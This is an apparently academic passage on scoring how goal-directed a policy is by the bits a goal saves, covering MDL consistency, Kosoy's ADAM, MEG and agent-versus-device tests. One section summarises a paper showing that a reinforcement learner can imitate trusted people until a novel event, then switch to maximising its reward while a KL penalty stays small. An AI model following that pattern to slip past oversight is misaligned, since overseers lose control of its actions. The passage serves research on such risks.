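The completed goal code satisfies the Kraft inequality, so the chance that it saves s bits or more on a policy drawn at random from the baseline is at most 2^(−s). This bound requires no assumptions about mice. A saving of 3.27 bits would happen by luck at most 10.4% of the time, whichever goal in the codebook produced it, so the evidence that this mouse's turns have anything to do with cheese is fairly weak. For the incomplete code's saving of 6.28 bits, the same formula would have given 1.3%.

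Statisticians usually want more than this. They want a method to be consistent, which means that as data accumulate it settles on the source that produced them. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, proved results of this kind for estimators that minimise description length. They bounded the rate of convergence by a quantity called the index of resolvability, which they gave in its proper form in *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"* (1991):

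R_n(p) = min_q [ L(q)/n + D(p‖q) ].

Here p is the true source, q ranges over the models, L(q) is the length of q's description, and D(p‖q) is the average number of extra bits per observation from coding with q when p is true. If p is one of the models and takes 6 bits to describe, the index is at most 6/n. It shrinks as the number of observations n grows because the description's fixed length is divided among more of them.

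For a policy known in full, n is 1 and the index doesn't shrink. The mouse's 20 turns are parts of one observation, unless we add an assumption about how the mouse produces each turn. We will get no later data that could reveal that a goal fits by luck. We therefore lose any assurance that the shortest description identifies the source of the behaviour, although the count of bits saved remains exact.

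We could instead take the data to be a growing record of actions. A utility function must then give a probability to each action, and a simple way to do this is to assume that the mouse turns toward the cheese except for random errors at a constant rate. If it errs one time in ten, each turn takes 0.47 bits to encode on average instead of 1. Over 1,000 different junctions, that saves 531 bits. Encoding the goal takes 6 of those bits and the error rate another 5.3, which leaves a saving of about 520. If the mouse really errs this way, its actions are the sort of data that the consistency theorems describe.

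The record has to contain new situations. A mouse with a fixed policy would repeat the same 20 turns on every run through the same maze, and the repeats would provide no further evidence about its goal. A policy also specifies what the mouse would have done after histories that never occurred, and a record leaves this out. Using the theorems therefore means accepting a less complete description of the system.

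### When every model is slightly wrong

People make more mistakes in difficult situations than in easy ones, so a model with a constant error rate is wrong even if it specifies the right goal. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, showed that minimum description length can keep failing however much data it is given when no model on the list matches the true source, a condition called misspecification. Their paper concerns classifiers, which assign one of two labels to each input. The result applies directly to goals if we treat the input as a situation, the label as the action taken, and the classifier as the action that a goal recommends.

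In one version of their construction, there is one good rule and an infinite list of bad ones, and 60% of situations are hard. Every rule predicts the action correctly in easy situations, but in hard ones the good rule is wrong a third of the time and each bad rule is wrong half the time. The good rule is therefore wrong in 20% of all situations and each bad rule in 30%.

After 1,000 situations, describing the good rule's errors takes about 720 bits. About 600 of those situations are hard, and guessing by coin toss gets all of them right with probability 2^(−600). But the list of rules is endless, so somewhere around position 2^600 there will be a bad rule that has been right every time by luck. Stating its position takes about 600 bits, and it has no errors to describe, so it gives a shorter code than the good rule.

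With more data this particular rule starts to fail, but by then another rule further down the list has made no errors so far. At 2,000 situations, the code using that rule takes about 1,200 bits, against 1,440 for the code using the best rule. However much data arrives, the method chooses a rule that errs on 30% of new cases over one that errs on 20%. The theorem even allows constructions in which the best rule errs on 20% of cases and the chosen rule on almost 36%.

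The result requires a list rich enough to supply a lucky rule at every sample size, so it doesn't apply to finite lists such as the codebook of sixteen goals. The number of bits needed to name the k-th rule must also grow no faster than about log₂ k. If it grows as a larger multiple of log₂ k, the possible gap gets smaller. Kolmogorov complexity meets this second condition when a short program can compute each rule from its position on the list, so a search over all computable goals is exposed to the problem. Grünwald and Langford concede that their way of turning two-valued classifiers into probabilities is less common in practice than the same method for real-valued ones. No one has shown that the failure occurs with realistic goals, but the usual assurance that more data will correct a mistake doesn't hold in general.

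Other criteria avoid it. The paper proves that choosing the rule with the smallest value of

error rate on the data + √[(ln(1/P) + ln m) / 2m]

is consistent, where P is the rule's prior weight and m the number of situations. After 1,000 situations, the lucky rule has no errors but scores 0.46, because its description is so long. If the good rule takes 6 bits to name, it scores 0.27 and wins. This criterion doesn't trade a bit of description for a bit of fit, so the one-for-one exchange that makes the goal code natural is also what lets it fail here.

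A milder form of the same issue arises even when the true source is on the list. Grünwald and Roos report that Barron and Cover's theorem requires the weights 2^(−L(q)) to have a finite sum even after each is raised to some power below 1. The weights 2^(−K(U)) fail this test because the code lengths K(U) are too short for the sum to stay finite. Multiplying K(U) by 1.01 would fix this. In the score βg − K(U), that corresponds to setting β, the weight on competence, just under 1. The difference probably matters little for convergence, since Grünwald and Langford say that consistency with a correct model requires almost no conditions on the prior.

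### Regularity without a true source

Rissanen would not have accepted consistency as the test. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998) reject the usual assumption that data are a sample from some imagined population, because nobody could verify it. In their view, the aim of modelling is to find distributions that express the regular features of the data, not to estimate a true distribution, and code length measures how well a distribution does this. They treat even the laws of nature as models, ones that restrict the data so tightly that little is left to describe. They also accept that no algorithm can find the best of all computable models, so the result is always the best model on some list.

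This position suits a policy known in full, because a single policy is not a sample of anything. "The mouse is after cheese" means that counting cheese captures 3.27 bits of regularity in the mouse's turns, and that no other goal in the codebook does better. It doesn't mean that the mouse has a cheese-counting function in its head or that observing it at 20 more junctions would confirm the goal.

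Rissanen's principle uses K(U) only as a code length, while Kosoy's formula treats 2^(−K(U)) as part of a probability. The probability interpretation is a stronger claim because it also assumes that agents are more likely to have simple goals than complex ones.

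## When naming a goal shortens the description of a policy

The savings in the maze all come from comparison with a uniform baseline, which uses one bit per junction whatever the mouse does. Even "always left" takes as many bits as a run of coin tosses, so a description that names a goal can be much shorter. In a maze of 1,000 junctions, describing a mouse that finds all the cheese takes 1,000 bits without a goal. "Count the cheese" takes 6 bits and the cut-off at most 9.4, so naming the goal saves at least 984 bits.

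Naming a goal saves fewer bits when the baseline gives shorter codewords to regular behaviour. The extreme case is a simplicity baseline, which gives each policy π a probability of about 2^(−K(π)), where K(π) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes π. This baseline already describes π in about K(π) bits, and naming a goal saves almost none of them.

### The cap under a simplicity baseline

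Suppose the number of policies is finite and a program can compute the expected utility of each one from U and a fixed environment. Let the programs that K counts read the environment for free, as the decoder of the goal code does. One of these programs contains U, works out the expected utility of every policy, and prints the first policy in alphabetical order that has the highest. Its length is K(U) + c, where c is the length of the search instructions and doesn't depend on U. If π* is the policy it prints, then

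K(π*) ≤ K(U) + c.

No policy scores higher than π*, so π* belongs to the high-scoring set T of every policy, clumsy or expert. The baseline probability of T is therefore at least that of π*, which is about 2^(−K(U) − c). Taking minus the logarithm gives

g ≤ K(U) + c.

The goal code saves g − K(U) bits, so it saves at most c, and the cut-off reduces even that.

The proof relies on a general fact about codes. A simplicity baseline already covers every possible program for a policy, including programs that consist of a goal and an index. If a goal gives the shortest description of the mouse's policy, the baseline has already used that description to calculate the policy's complexity.

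The constant c is small. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar constant as the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The paper uses the cap in an argument about reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to earn reward. Developers often penalise such a system for moving away from a trusted "base policy", and measure the distance by KL divergence. For a deterministic policy, this divergence is the number of bits needed to encode the policy's actions using the base policy's probabilities as a baseline.

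Cohen and colleagues take as the base policy an ideal Bayesian imitator of trusted people that favours short programs. They prove that some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while its divergence from the imitator stays below a bound that doesn't grow with time. Apart from the choice of units, the bound is the sum of the complexity K(U) of the goal U, the complexity of some event that has never happened before, the complexity of a number that the search uses as its threshold, and a small constant. The policy imitates people until the event occurs and then starts maximising U. Because "maximise U from now on" is a short instruction, the penalty for following it is small. Their experiment with a language model supports other steps of the argument, but they note that its results are compatible with near-optimal policies not being simple in practice.

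Two earlier papers prove versions of the cap in which the reward is part of the environment. The appendix to *Jelly Bean World* (2020) shows that the complexity of an optimal policy exceeds that of its environment by at most a constant. The proof uses a program that simulates the environment, enumerates everything that could happen up to some distant time, and takes the best action. That time depends on the environment, so a strict proof would also count the bits needed to state it. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) finds that simple environments cannot have complex optimal action sequences.

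A very short policy can do well in an arbitrarily complex environment. The 2013 paper gives the example of an environment that produces an incompressible stream of observations and rewards the agent for copying each one, so the policy is just "copy the input".

These versions also show how much the saving depends on whether each code must include a description of the environment. If the programs behind the baseline cannot read the maze's map, the cap rises to K(U) plus the complexity of the map plus a constant. In an irregular maze of 1,000 junctions, the map takes about 1,000 bits, so a large saving is again possible. But the goal code then saves bits only because its decoder has a map and the baseline doesn't. An observer who had to describe the map as well as the goal would use about 1,000 bits on the map and save nothing. The rules of chess, by contrast, fit on a page, so a goal can save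 many bits against a uniform baseline even when the observer must also describe the environment.

### Charging for computation

Kosoy encountered this cap when she tried to define goal-directed behaviour in terms of description length. The obvious requirement was that a policy be much more complex than its utility function U and the agent's prior ζ (its initial beliefs about the environment) combined. She saw that this requirement fails under Kolmogorov complexity, because the phrase "the optimal policy for U and ζ" describes the policy with length K(U) + K(ζ) + O(1), where O(1) is a bounded constant.

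Her first solution was to charge for computation as well as program length. She treats a policy as a machine with a finite number of internal states. At each step the machine reads an observation, updates its state and chooses an action. A circuit of logic gates carries out the step, and a program prints the circuit. There are then five resources to count:

- the length of the program (description complexity);
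- the size of the circuit (computation time);
- the depth of the circuit or the number of bits that store the machine's state, whichever is greater (computation space);
- the time the program takes to print the circuit (precomputation time);
- the memory the program needs while doing so (precomputation space).

The computation terms correspond roughly to the resources needed to run a trained system, and the precomputation terms to those needed to train it. Kosoy combines all five terms into a single complexity C as a weighted sum. She takes the logarithm of the times first, so that searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as writing n bits into the program. She suggests a weight of 1 for description length.

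If each doubling of running time adds one bit, trying all 2^20 policies in the small maze adds 20 bits, which is as long as a table of the mouse's turns. But a program with the map can instead go from junction to junction and turn toward the cheese, which takes 20 steps and adds log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. In the maze of 1,000 junctions, the same method adds about 10 bits. Counting running time therefore raises the cap by only a few bits.

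In chess, by contrast, pursuing the goal well is much more complex than the goal itself, so naming the goal can save bits. Suppose each position allows 30 moves. Checking who won a finished game of 80 moves, counting both sides, means replaying it, which takes about 80 steps, or 6.3 bits if we take the base-2 logarithm. Choosing a move by examining every continuation ten moves deep means looking at 30^10, or about 590 trillion, lines of play, which takes 49 bits. Searching to the end of an 80-move game takes 393. The utility function requires only the check, while a policy that maximises it has to do something equivalent to the search.

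The size of the gap depends on the least combined program length and computation needed to play equally well, and exhaustive search rarely achieves that minimum. A program can store openings and endgames, which makes it longer but faster. It can also use a lot of precomputation to train a circuit that then plays quickly. Nobody knows the best mixture of these methods for expert chess, so nobody can say how many bits "playing for mate" saves by this measure. With a uniform baseline, one can find g by counting policies. Here, a large g means that no program that is both short and fast plays as well, which is very hard to prove.

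*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) cites several results on the difficulty of planning that suggest where naming a goal can save bits. If an agent can see the full state of its environment and the states can be listed, planning time grows as a power of the problem's size, which adds few bits on a logarithmic scale. If the agent sees only part of the state, it is much harder to decide whether any policy exceeds a given expected value, and some versions of planning are undecidable, meaning that no program solves every case. Naming a goal can therefore save the most bits in problems where good plans are easy to recognise but hard to find.

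Kosoy used C to define what she calls goal-directed intelligence. A policy π has at least s bits of it if, for some utility function U and prior ζ, every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + s.

Here ζ₀ is a standard prior that gives more weight to environments of low complexity, and the KL divergence D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far the agent's beliefs ζ depart from it. A penalty on U alone would not be enough, because any behaviour is optimal for an agent convinced that disaster will follow if it does anything else. Such a conviction rules out environments that are possible under ζ₀, which makes the divergence large.

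The measure depends on how heavily it penalizes the use of computing power, but Kosoy thinks that raising this penalty should lower a policy's score by no more than a constant. An agent that counts as clever under a light penalty would therefore still count as clever under a heavy one.

Counting computation restores the saving, but only through an accounting choice that needs defending. The policy's total includes the work of finding good actions, while the goal's total includes only the work of evaluating outcomes. If we also counted the search done by the decoder of the goal code, the goal's total could not fall below C(π) by more than a constant, because C(π) is already the lowest total for any program that computes the policy. So s measures how much harder the goal is to achieve than to state and evaluate, not a saving in the total needed to produce the behaviour. This is arguably closer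 to what people mean by competence, but it differs from the bits saved in the maze.

### The wrapper objection

A commenter on Kosoy's definition objected that it might not exclude any policy. A small wrapper around any policy's program turns it into the degenerate reward function, which gives reward whenever an action matches the policy's. This function is only slightly more complex than the policy, however much description length and computing time the policy needs. Any policy therefore seems able to count as a reward maximiser with very little added complexity.

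Kosoy answered that even a little extra description length is too much. For the wrapped function, C(U) is about equal to C(π), so the score is about zero. A goal counts in favour of a policy only if its description is much shorter than the policy's, so that the "overhead" is well below zero. The table of turns lost two bits in the maze for the same reason.

The commenter then argued that a small wrapper can also recover the policy from a short program that computes the reward, by trying each action and choosing the one that earns the reward. Any compression of the reward function would then compress the policy equally, so the policy could never be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy agreed that this holds for the contrived reward function but said that other reward functions could behave differently.

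The cap lets us say exactly when each of them is right. With plain Kolmogorov complexity and a computable environment, a short search program can recover a best policy from any utility function, so the commenter's second argument works for all goals. When computing time is limited, it works only for goals that are easy to maximise. The contrived reward function is one of these because it scores each action immediately. In chess, the result comes only at the end of the game, so trying each legal move doesn't show which one wins.

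### AIXI and uncomputable priors

Kosoy later realised that a definition based on program length alone could work if no program can carry out the search. Her example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI gives every computable environment a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program for that environment. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected utility under the resulting mixture.

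The mixture is not computable, even though each environment in it is. No program can compute the expected utilities exactly, so the proof of the cap fails at its first step. "The best policy for U under this prior" is still a short phrase, but there is no longer a program that prints that policy's actions. K measures only program length, so AIXI's complexity is infinite even though its goal and prior have short descriptions.

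This way out creates a problem for the coding view. The difference between the two complexities is still well defined, but no machine could recover the policy from the shorter message. To decode a goal code, a machine would have to work out which policies belong to the high-scoring set, and it can't do that with an uncomputable prior. *On the Computability of AIXI* also questions whether such an agent is a useful ideal. It proposes that a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, which means that an algorithm can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one. AIXI in its standard form does not meet this requirement.

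*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* builds on this idea with the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). ADAM takes the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π, subtracts K(U, M), and maximizes the difference over goals U and universal machines M. M again stands for the agent's prior.

Kosoy lists four properties of the measure. AIXI's score is infinite, because no computable policy does as well. The score of any computable policy π is at most about K(π), because π itself is one of the policies over which the minimum is taken. She interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Some computable policies have arbitrarily high scores that are close to their own complexity, so almost all of their description serves a goal. Changing the universal machine that defines K changes the score by at most a constant.

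The last property distinguishes ADAM from an older measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages a policy's performance over all computable environments, giving simple ones the most weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure. But the choice of universal machine determines which environments count as simple, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. Kosoy gives the example of a machine that makes AIXI repeat one action forever, because the resulting prior puts so much weight on environments where any other action leads to an inescapable hell. ADAM can give such a policy a low score because it considers every prior and penalizes the strange ones.

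### Random policies and two variants

Kosoy considers two other definitions. One replaces the simplest policy in the high-scoring set with the set's total probability:

ADAM′(π) = sup over U and M of [ −log₂ ξ(T) − K(U, M) ],

where ξ is a simplicity baseline and "sup" means the largest value that the difference reaches or approaches. This is the number of bits saved by an incomplete goal code that also has to pay for the agent's beliefs. The other, ADAM″, doesn't choose the best pair of goal and prior. It averages 1/ξ(T) over all pairs, with simple pairs weighted most, and takes the logarithm of the average. Up to a constant, ADAM′ is no greater than either of the other two. Nobody has shown whether all three agree. Kosoy slightly prefers the original because she can prove the third property for it. For the variants, she knows that scores can be arbitrarily high but not that they can come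 close to a policy's full complexity.

A good measure should also give low scores to accidental behaviour. A short deterministic program can't produce a high-scoring policy, because the policy can't be much more complex than the program, and a policy's ADAM score exceeds its complexity by at most a constant. Access to coin tosses removes this limit, because most long strings of tosses are complex. Kosoy conjectures that the resulting policies are still unlikely to look like agents. If a program ϖ turns coin tosses into policies, she expects their average ADAM score to be at most about K(ϖ).

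For ADAM′ the conjecture follows from the Kraft inequality, at least when the number of policies is finite. A simplicity baseline can produce a policy by drawing the program ϖ and then the coin tosses, so −log₂ of the probability of any set of policies is at most K(ϖ) + c bits larger under the baseline than under ϖ. For a given goal and prior, the probability that ϖ produces a policy from its own top 2^(−K(U, M) − s) share is at most that share. These probabilities sum to at most 2^(−s) over all goals and priors, because the weights 2^(−K(U, M)) sum to at most 1. The probability of a score more than s bits above K(ϖ) + c is therefore at most 2^(−s), and the average score exceeds K(ϖ) + c by less than 1.5 bits. The argument doesn't settle the conjecture for ADAM itself, which can be larger than ADAM′.

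### Why Kosoy calls the unbounded measure a toy

AIXI's infinite score depends on it being exactly optimal. A program that only has to come close can be short, as the proof by Cohen and colleagues shows. Expected utilities under AIXI's prior are uncomputable, but a program can approximate them from below by running more and more environments for longer and longer. It can therefore search for a policy whose expected utility exceeds a threshold v, and will find one if v is below the best possible value.

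This gives a bound on the score of any imperfect agent. Suppose U takes values from 0 to 1 over a finite number of steps, and π falls short of the best expected utility by δ. Choose a threshold v that is at least the value of π and below the best value. The search then finds a policy that does better than π, and its program has length K(U, M) + K(v) + d, where d is a constant. So this goal and prior contribute at most K(v) + d bits to the score of π. If δ is one millionth, some v in the gap has 20 binary digits, and stating the number of digits takes about 10 more bits. The agent then gets at most about 30 bits plus a constant for this goal, however difficult the goal is to achieve.

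A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* made a related point about agents much closer to perfect, using computable approximations to AIXI that improve as a number n grows. Such an agent's program consists of a general algorithm of C₀ bits, plus U and n. A huge n can have a tiny description if it is the value of a fast-growing function. For example, the Ackermann function A(x, y) has a value of 19,729 digits at A(4, 2). With n = A(k, k), the agent's complexity is at most about C₀ + K(U) + log₂ k bits.

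The commenter argued that such an agent's score is at most about 2C₀ + log₂ k. Let U′ be the utility function that explains the agent best. If U′ is not much simpler than U, the bound follows because the agent itself has a short program. If U′ is much simpler, an equally good approximation to AIXI with goal U′ also has a short program and should do at least as well on U′ as the original agent. The commenter admitted that this last step is an assumption that may fail for some goals. It is still plausible because an agent built to pursue U′ should usually beat one built to pursue something else.

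Kosoy accepted the point, which is why she calls the unbounded version a toy. Including a penalty for computation, as C does, prevents the trick with Ackermann's function. The description of A(4, 2) is short, but running a program for that many steps adds about 65,536 bits for time alone.

A discussion about simple machines shows how fragile the unbounded version is. A policy that an n-state machine can carry out takes at most about n log₂ n bits to describe, up to a constant factor, so its score can't exceed that. Kosoy asked whether scores ever get close to this limit. One commenter suggested that they can't, because a short program could try all machines up to a given size and imitate the best. Kosoy replied that no program can identify the best, because that would require computing expected utilities under an uncomputable prior. The commenter also proposed using only utility functions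 that a program can compare exactly. Kosoy answered that these depend on a finite number of time steps and their optimal policies have finite descriptions, so the scores are bounded.

### Regularities that are not goals

The uniform baseline has the opposite fault to the simplicity baseline, because a goal can get credit for any regularity it happens to share with the policy. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) studies policies that divide an ordered set of situations into a few regions with one action in each. With one variable, the points where the action changes are enough to reconstruct the whole policy. With more variables, the boundaries are curves or surfaces. Pokou shows that, for sufficiently regular policies, the complexity of these boundaries determines how much information the policy contains, regardless of how many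 situations there are.

Suppose a heater distinguishes 1,000 temperatures and runs whenever the room is below a fixed threshold. Describing this policy takes 1,000 bits under a uniform baseline. Stating the threshold takes only log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits, plus a few more to say that the rule is a threshold. This saves nearly 990 bits without mentioning a goal. Describing the heater as balancing comfort against the price of fuel would take more bits, because stating that price precisely enough to fix the threshold also takes about 10 bits, and we would still have to describe the rest of the goal. The goal therefore appears to explain almost everything the heater does when compared with a uniform baseline, but it explains nothing more than a baseline that already includes threshold rules.

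Naming a goal saves more bits when the same goal produces different rules in different places. Suppose the heater's controller runs in 50 rooms that lose heat at different rates, so the best threshold differs from room to room. Listing the 50 thresholds separately takes about 500 bits. If each threshold depends on the price of fuel, there are at most 50,000 prices at which any of them changes, so about 16 bits are enough to state the price precisely enough. A decoder that knows how each room loses heat can then calculate all 50 thresholds from the price. Even with 100 bits for the rest of the goal and the cut-off, naming the goal saves almost 400 bits over the best description in terms of thresholds.

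## Other ways of scoring goals by the bits they save

When the baseline already includes threshold rules, a goal gets credit only for what those rules leave unexplained, as with the heater in 50 rooms. A goal's score therefore depends on which description it is compared with and which parts of the message are counted. Researchers have proposed several scores that differ on both points. Most are defined by prediction or probability instead of code length, but we can translate one into the other. Several of the papers also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that we may treat a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict it.

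### A softly rational model against a uniform guess

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer predicts a system's actions by assuming the system pursues a utility function U than by guessing uniformly among the available actions.

The goal-based prediction comes from a softly rational policy, which makes an error less often the more that error costs. For a single decision in situation s, it takes action a with probability proportional to exp(λ · E[U | a, s]). The rationality parameter λ sets the level of competence. At λ = 0 the choice is uniform, at high λ the policy almost always takes the best action, and at negative λ it prefers bad ones. MacDermott and colleagues use this model because, among all policies with a given expected utility, it is the most random,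 so it assumes nothing beyond a goal and a level of competence. The score is

MEG_U(π) = max_λ E_π Σ_D [ log π_λ(D) − log(1/|D|) ],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions D, |D| is the number of actions available at each, π_λ(D) is the probability that the softly rational policy gives to the action taken, and E_π is the average over the histories that π produces.

With logarithms to base 2, the codeword for an action has length −log π_λ(D) under the softly rational model and log |D| under a uniform code. MEG is therefore the average number of bits saved by coding the actions with the model instead of the uniform code. The paper uses natural logarithms, so it measures MEG in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. In its main example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best λ gives a model that also predicts 0.8, which codes the move in 0.72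 bits on average instead of 1. The saving is 0.28 bits, or 0.19 nats. If the mouse always went to the cheese, the saving would be 1 bit.

MEG leaves out the bits needed to state U. It also leaves out the bits for λ, which the observer picks after seeing the policy, so it has the same gap as the incomplete goal code, which left out the cut-off. In the maze of 20 junctions, the mouse that finds 18 pieces of cheese has a MEG of 10.62 bits, because a model that gives it a 90% chance of turning the right way at each junction codes its turns in 9.38 bits instead of 20. Stating λ with the normalised maximum likelihood code would take 2.65 of the saved bits, and stating "count the cheese" would take another 6, leaving 1.97.

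The goal code describes a complete policy, while MEG covers only the histories that the policy produces, weighted by how often they occur. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different MEG scores if they act differently at the start and so spend their time in different states.

Choosing the best λ does keep the score from depending on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the observer always used λ = 1, with reaching the cheese worth +1 and missing it −1. The model would then code the successful mouse's move in 0.18 bits. Doubling both rewards would shorten this to 0.026 bits, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed although its goal is the same. If the observer can choose λ, halving it cancels the doubling.

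### Why the cheese-avoider scores as high

The paper proves that multiplying U by any nonzero number leaves MEG unchanged. This includes negative numbers, so a goal and its opposite always get the same score. In the maze, a mouse that finds only 2 pieces gets 10.62 bits for "count the cheese", because a negative λ predicts its turns just as well. The goal code gives the same mouse a g of almost zero.

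MacDermott and colleagues defend this symmetry by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. They also suggest a fix: making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. Another fix is to allow only λ ≥ 0. The avoider's best model is then the uniform one, which saves no bits. This restriction also reduces the number of bits needed to state λ from 2.65 to 1.87, because the code no longer reserves short codewords for avoiders.

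### When the utility function is unknown

If the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG takes the highest score over a whole class of utility functions, again without counting the bits needed to specify which one was chosen. If the class is rich enough and defined on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the class includes a degenerate utility function that rewards exactly the actions the policy takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility on variables that exclude the actions, such as the states of the environment. A footnote mentions penalising complex utility functions as an alternative.

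A utility function that leaves out the actions can still contain a table of the mouse's turns, because each turn in the maze leads to a different place. Such a function, defined on places, scores the full 20 bits. Allowing only functions of the total amount of cheese rules out the table but not the goal "find exactly 18 pieces". A model that tracks the total can spread its probability over the 190 ways of doing this, which gives the mouse 12.43 bits, 1.81 more than it gets for wanting as much cheese as possible. It has this advantage only because the score leaves out the bits needed to specify the number 18. Picking one of the 21 possible totals would take 4.39 bits.

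MEG doesn't count the bits needed to describe a goal, which also matters for a theorem about intermediate goals. Suppose a system's actions affect next week only through what happens tomorrow. Then its MEG with respect to tomorrow is at least as high as with respect to next week. The proof replaces each utility function for next week with one that gives every possible tomorrow the average utility of the weeks that follow it. MEG adds no bits for this substitution. If the decoder had no model of how tomorrow leads to next week, a goal code would have to describe that too, so the more distant goal could take fewer bits.

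### Tests in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square above where its move would have put it. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. For each policy, they calculated MEG for this reward. They also used a small neural network to represent candidate utility functions on squares, and searched for the one with the highest MEG.

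In one experiment the policies took random actions with a probability ε between 0.1 and 0.9. At ε = 0.1, MEG was 2.4 nats for the reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. At ε = 0.5 it was 0.20 and 2.9, and at ε = 0.9 both values were below 0.1. The 2.4 is probably low because a softly rational agent rarely makes a disastrous mistake, while an agent that errs at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to waste a move. The network can partly make up for this mismatch by learning a utility function that penalizes such errors less.

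In the other experiment the policies were optimal and the goal region grew from one square to four:

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the reward (nats) | MEG for the best function found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The paper's explanation for the fall in the middle column is much like the goal code's. More policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The small rise from three squares to four doesn't fit this explanation, and the paper doesn't discuss it. The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares describes the agent better. With one goal square, the search found a function that scored below the reward itself. The paper warns that the search gives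 only a lower bound.

Counting the bits needed to describe the utility function could change the right-hand column completely. The highest score in that column is 35.4 nats, or about 51 bits. A table that gave each of the 40 squares one of four values would take 80 bits, so the function would save bits only if it had a description shorter than 51 bits, such as "reach the two nearest goal squares".

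### Agents against devices

MEG's uniform guess is a weak baseline, since a goal can predict even a mouse that always turns left better than the guess does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goals with mechanical rules instead. In the paper, a device is a system described by how it responds to inputs, and an agent is a system described by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. For a thermostat, both descriptions are about equally short. The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, since "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

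Their method gives devices and agents a prior probability of 1/2 each and then applies Bayes' rule to an observed sequence of actions:

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability of the actions averaged over all agents, and M_d is the same average over devices. A probability of 2^(−L) corresponds to a code of L bits, so the odds depend only on the difference between the two code lengths. If the agent code is 10 bits shorter, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the system is an agent.

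The agent code includes almost everything that MEG leaves out. The tests use four possible goals with equal priors, so naming one takes 2 bits. The agent takes a best action except when it makes a random error, and Orseau and colleagues average over all error rates from 0 to 1. The resulting code is as long as one that gives the number of best actions among the T actions, in log₂(T + 1) bits, and then identifies which ones they were. The agent code also includes the bits needed to choose among tied best actions and among wrong ones.

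If we apply this code to the maze, with 6 bits for the goal as before, the methods compare as follows:

| Code | Bits for the goal | Bits for the turns (18 pieces) | Saved (18 pieces) | Saved (2 pieces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal code with cut-off | 6 | 10.73 | 3.27 | −9.01 |
| MEG | 0 | 9.38 | 10.62 | 10.62 |
| Orseau and colleagues | 6 | 11.96 | 2.04 | 2.04 |

The cheese-avoider scores well here too, because the possible error rates include those near 100%. With four actions, as in the paper's tests, avoiding the best one leaves three, which saves at most 0.42 bits per step.

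The devices in the tests respond to their last move and the contents of the next square, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. The code adapts to the rule as it encodes each action. Encoding the first action in a new situation takes 2 bits. If the device repeats that action in the same situation, encoding it takes 1.32 bits the second time and 1 bit the third.

Orseau and colleagues drew six paths through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The balloons are the four possible goals. Converted from nats to bits, and with a uniform code added where the paper gives the number of steps, the results are:

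| Path | Uniform | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, 25 steps | 50 | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | – | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Detour to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 132 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Turning at each wall | – | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Changing balloons on the way | – | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 200 | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The detour still counts as an agent's work, although the shortest route to the blue balloon takes only 36 steps. For the path that turns at walls, the paper reports a log probability of 17.24 nats against an agent, but its code lengths imply 25.46. Either figure makes it overwhelmingly likely that a device produced the path. The agent code couldn't describe this system as one that "wants to avoid walls", as a person might, because the list of goals includes only balloons.

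The path that changes balloons requires a model in which the agent can change its goal. The model allows a switch at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), so each switch adds to the code length. Without this option, the agent code takes 132.9 bits, which is longer than the device code.

For random moves, the method gives a 92% probability that the system is a device, but both codes are longer than a plain list of the moves. If uniform guessing were a third candidate with the same prior, it would get about 95%. A high probability for one description therefore doesn't mean that it explains anything. The method behaves sensibly on paths chosen to illustrate it, but the tests don't show how it would do against devices that have access to their own position.

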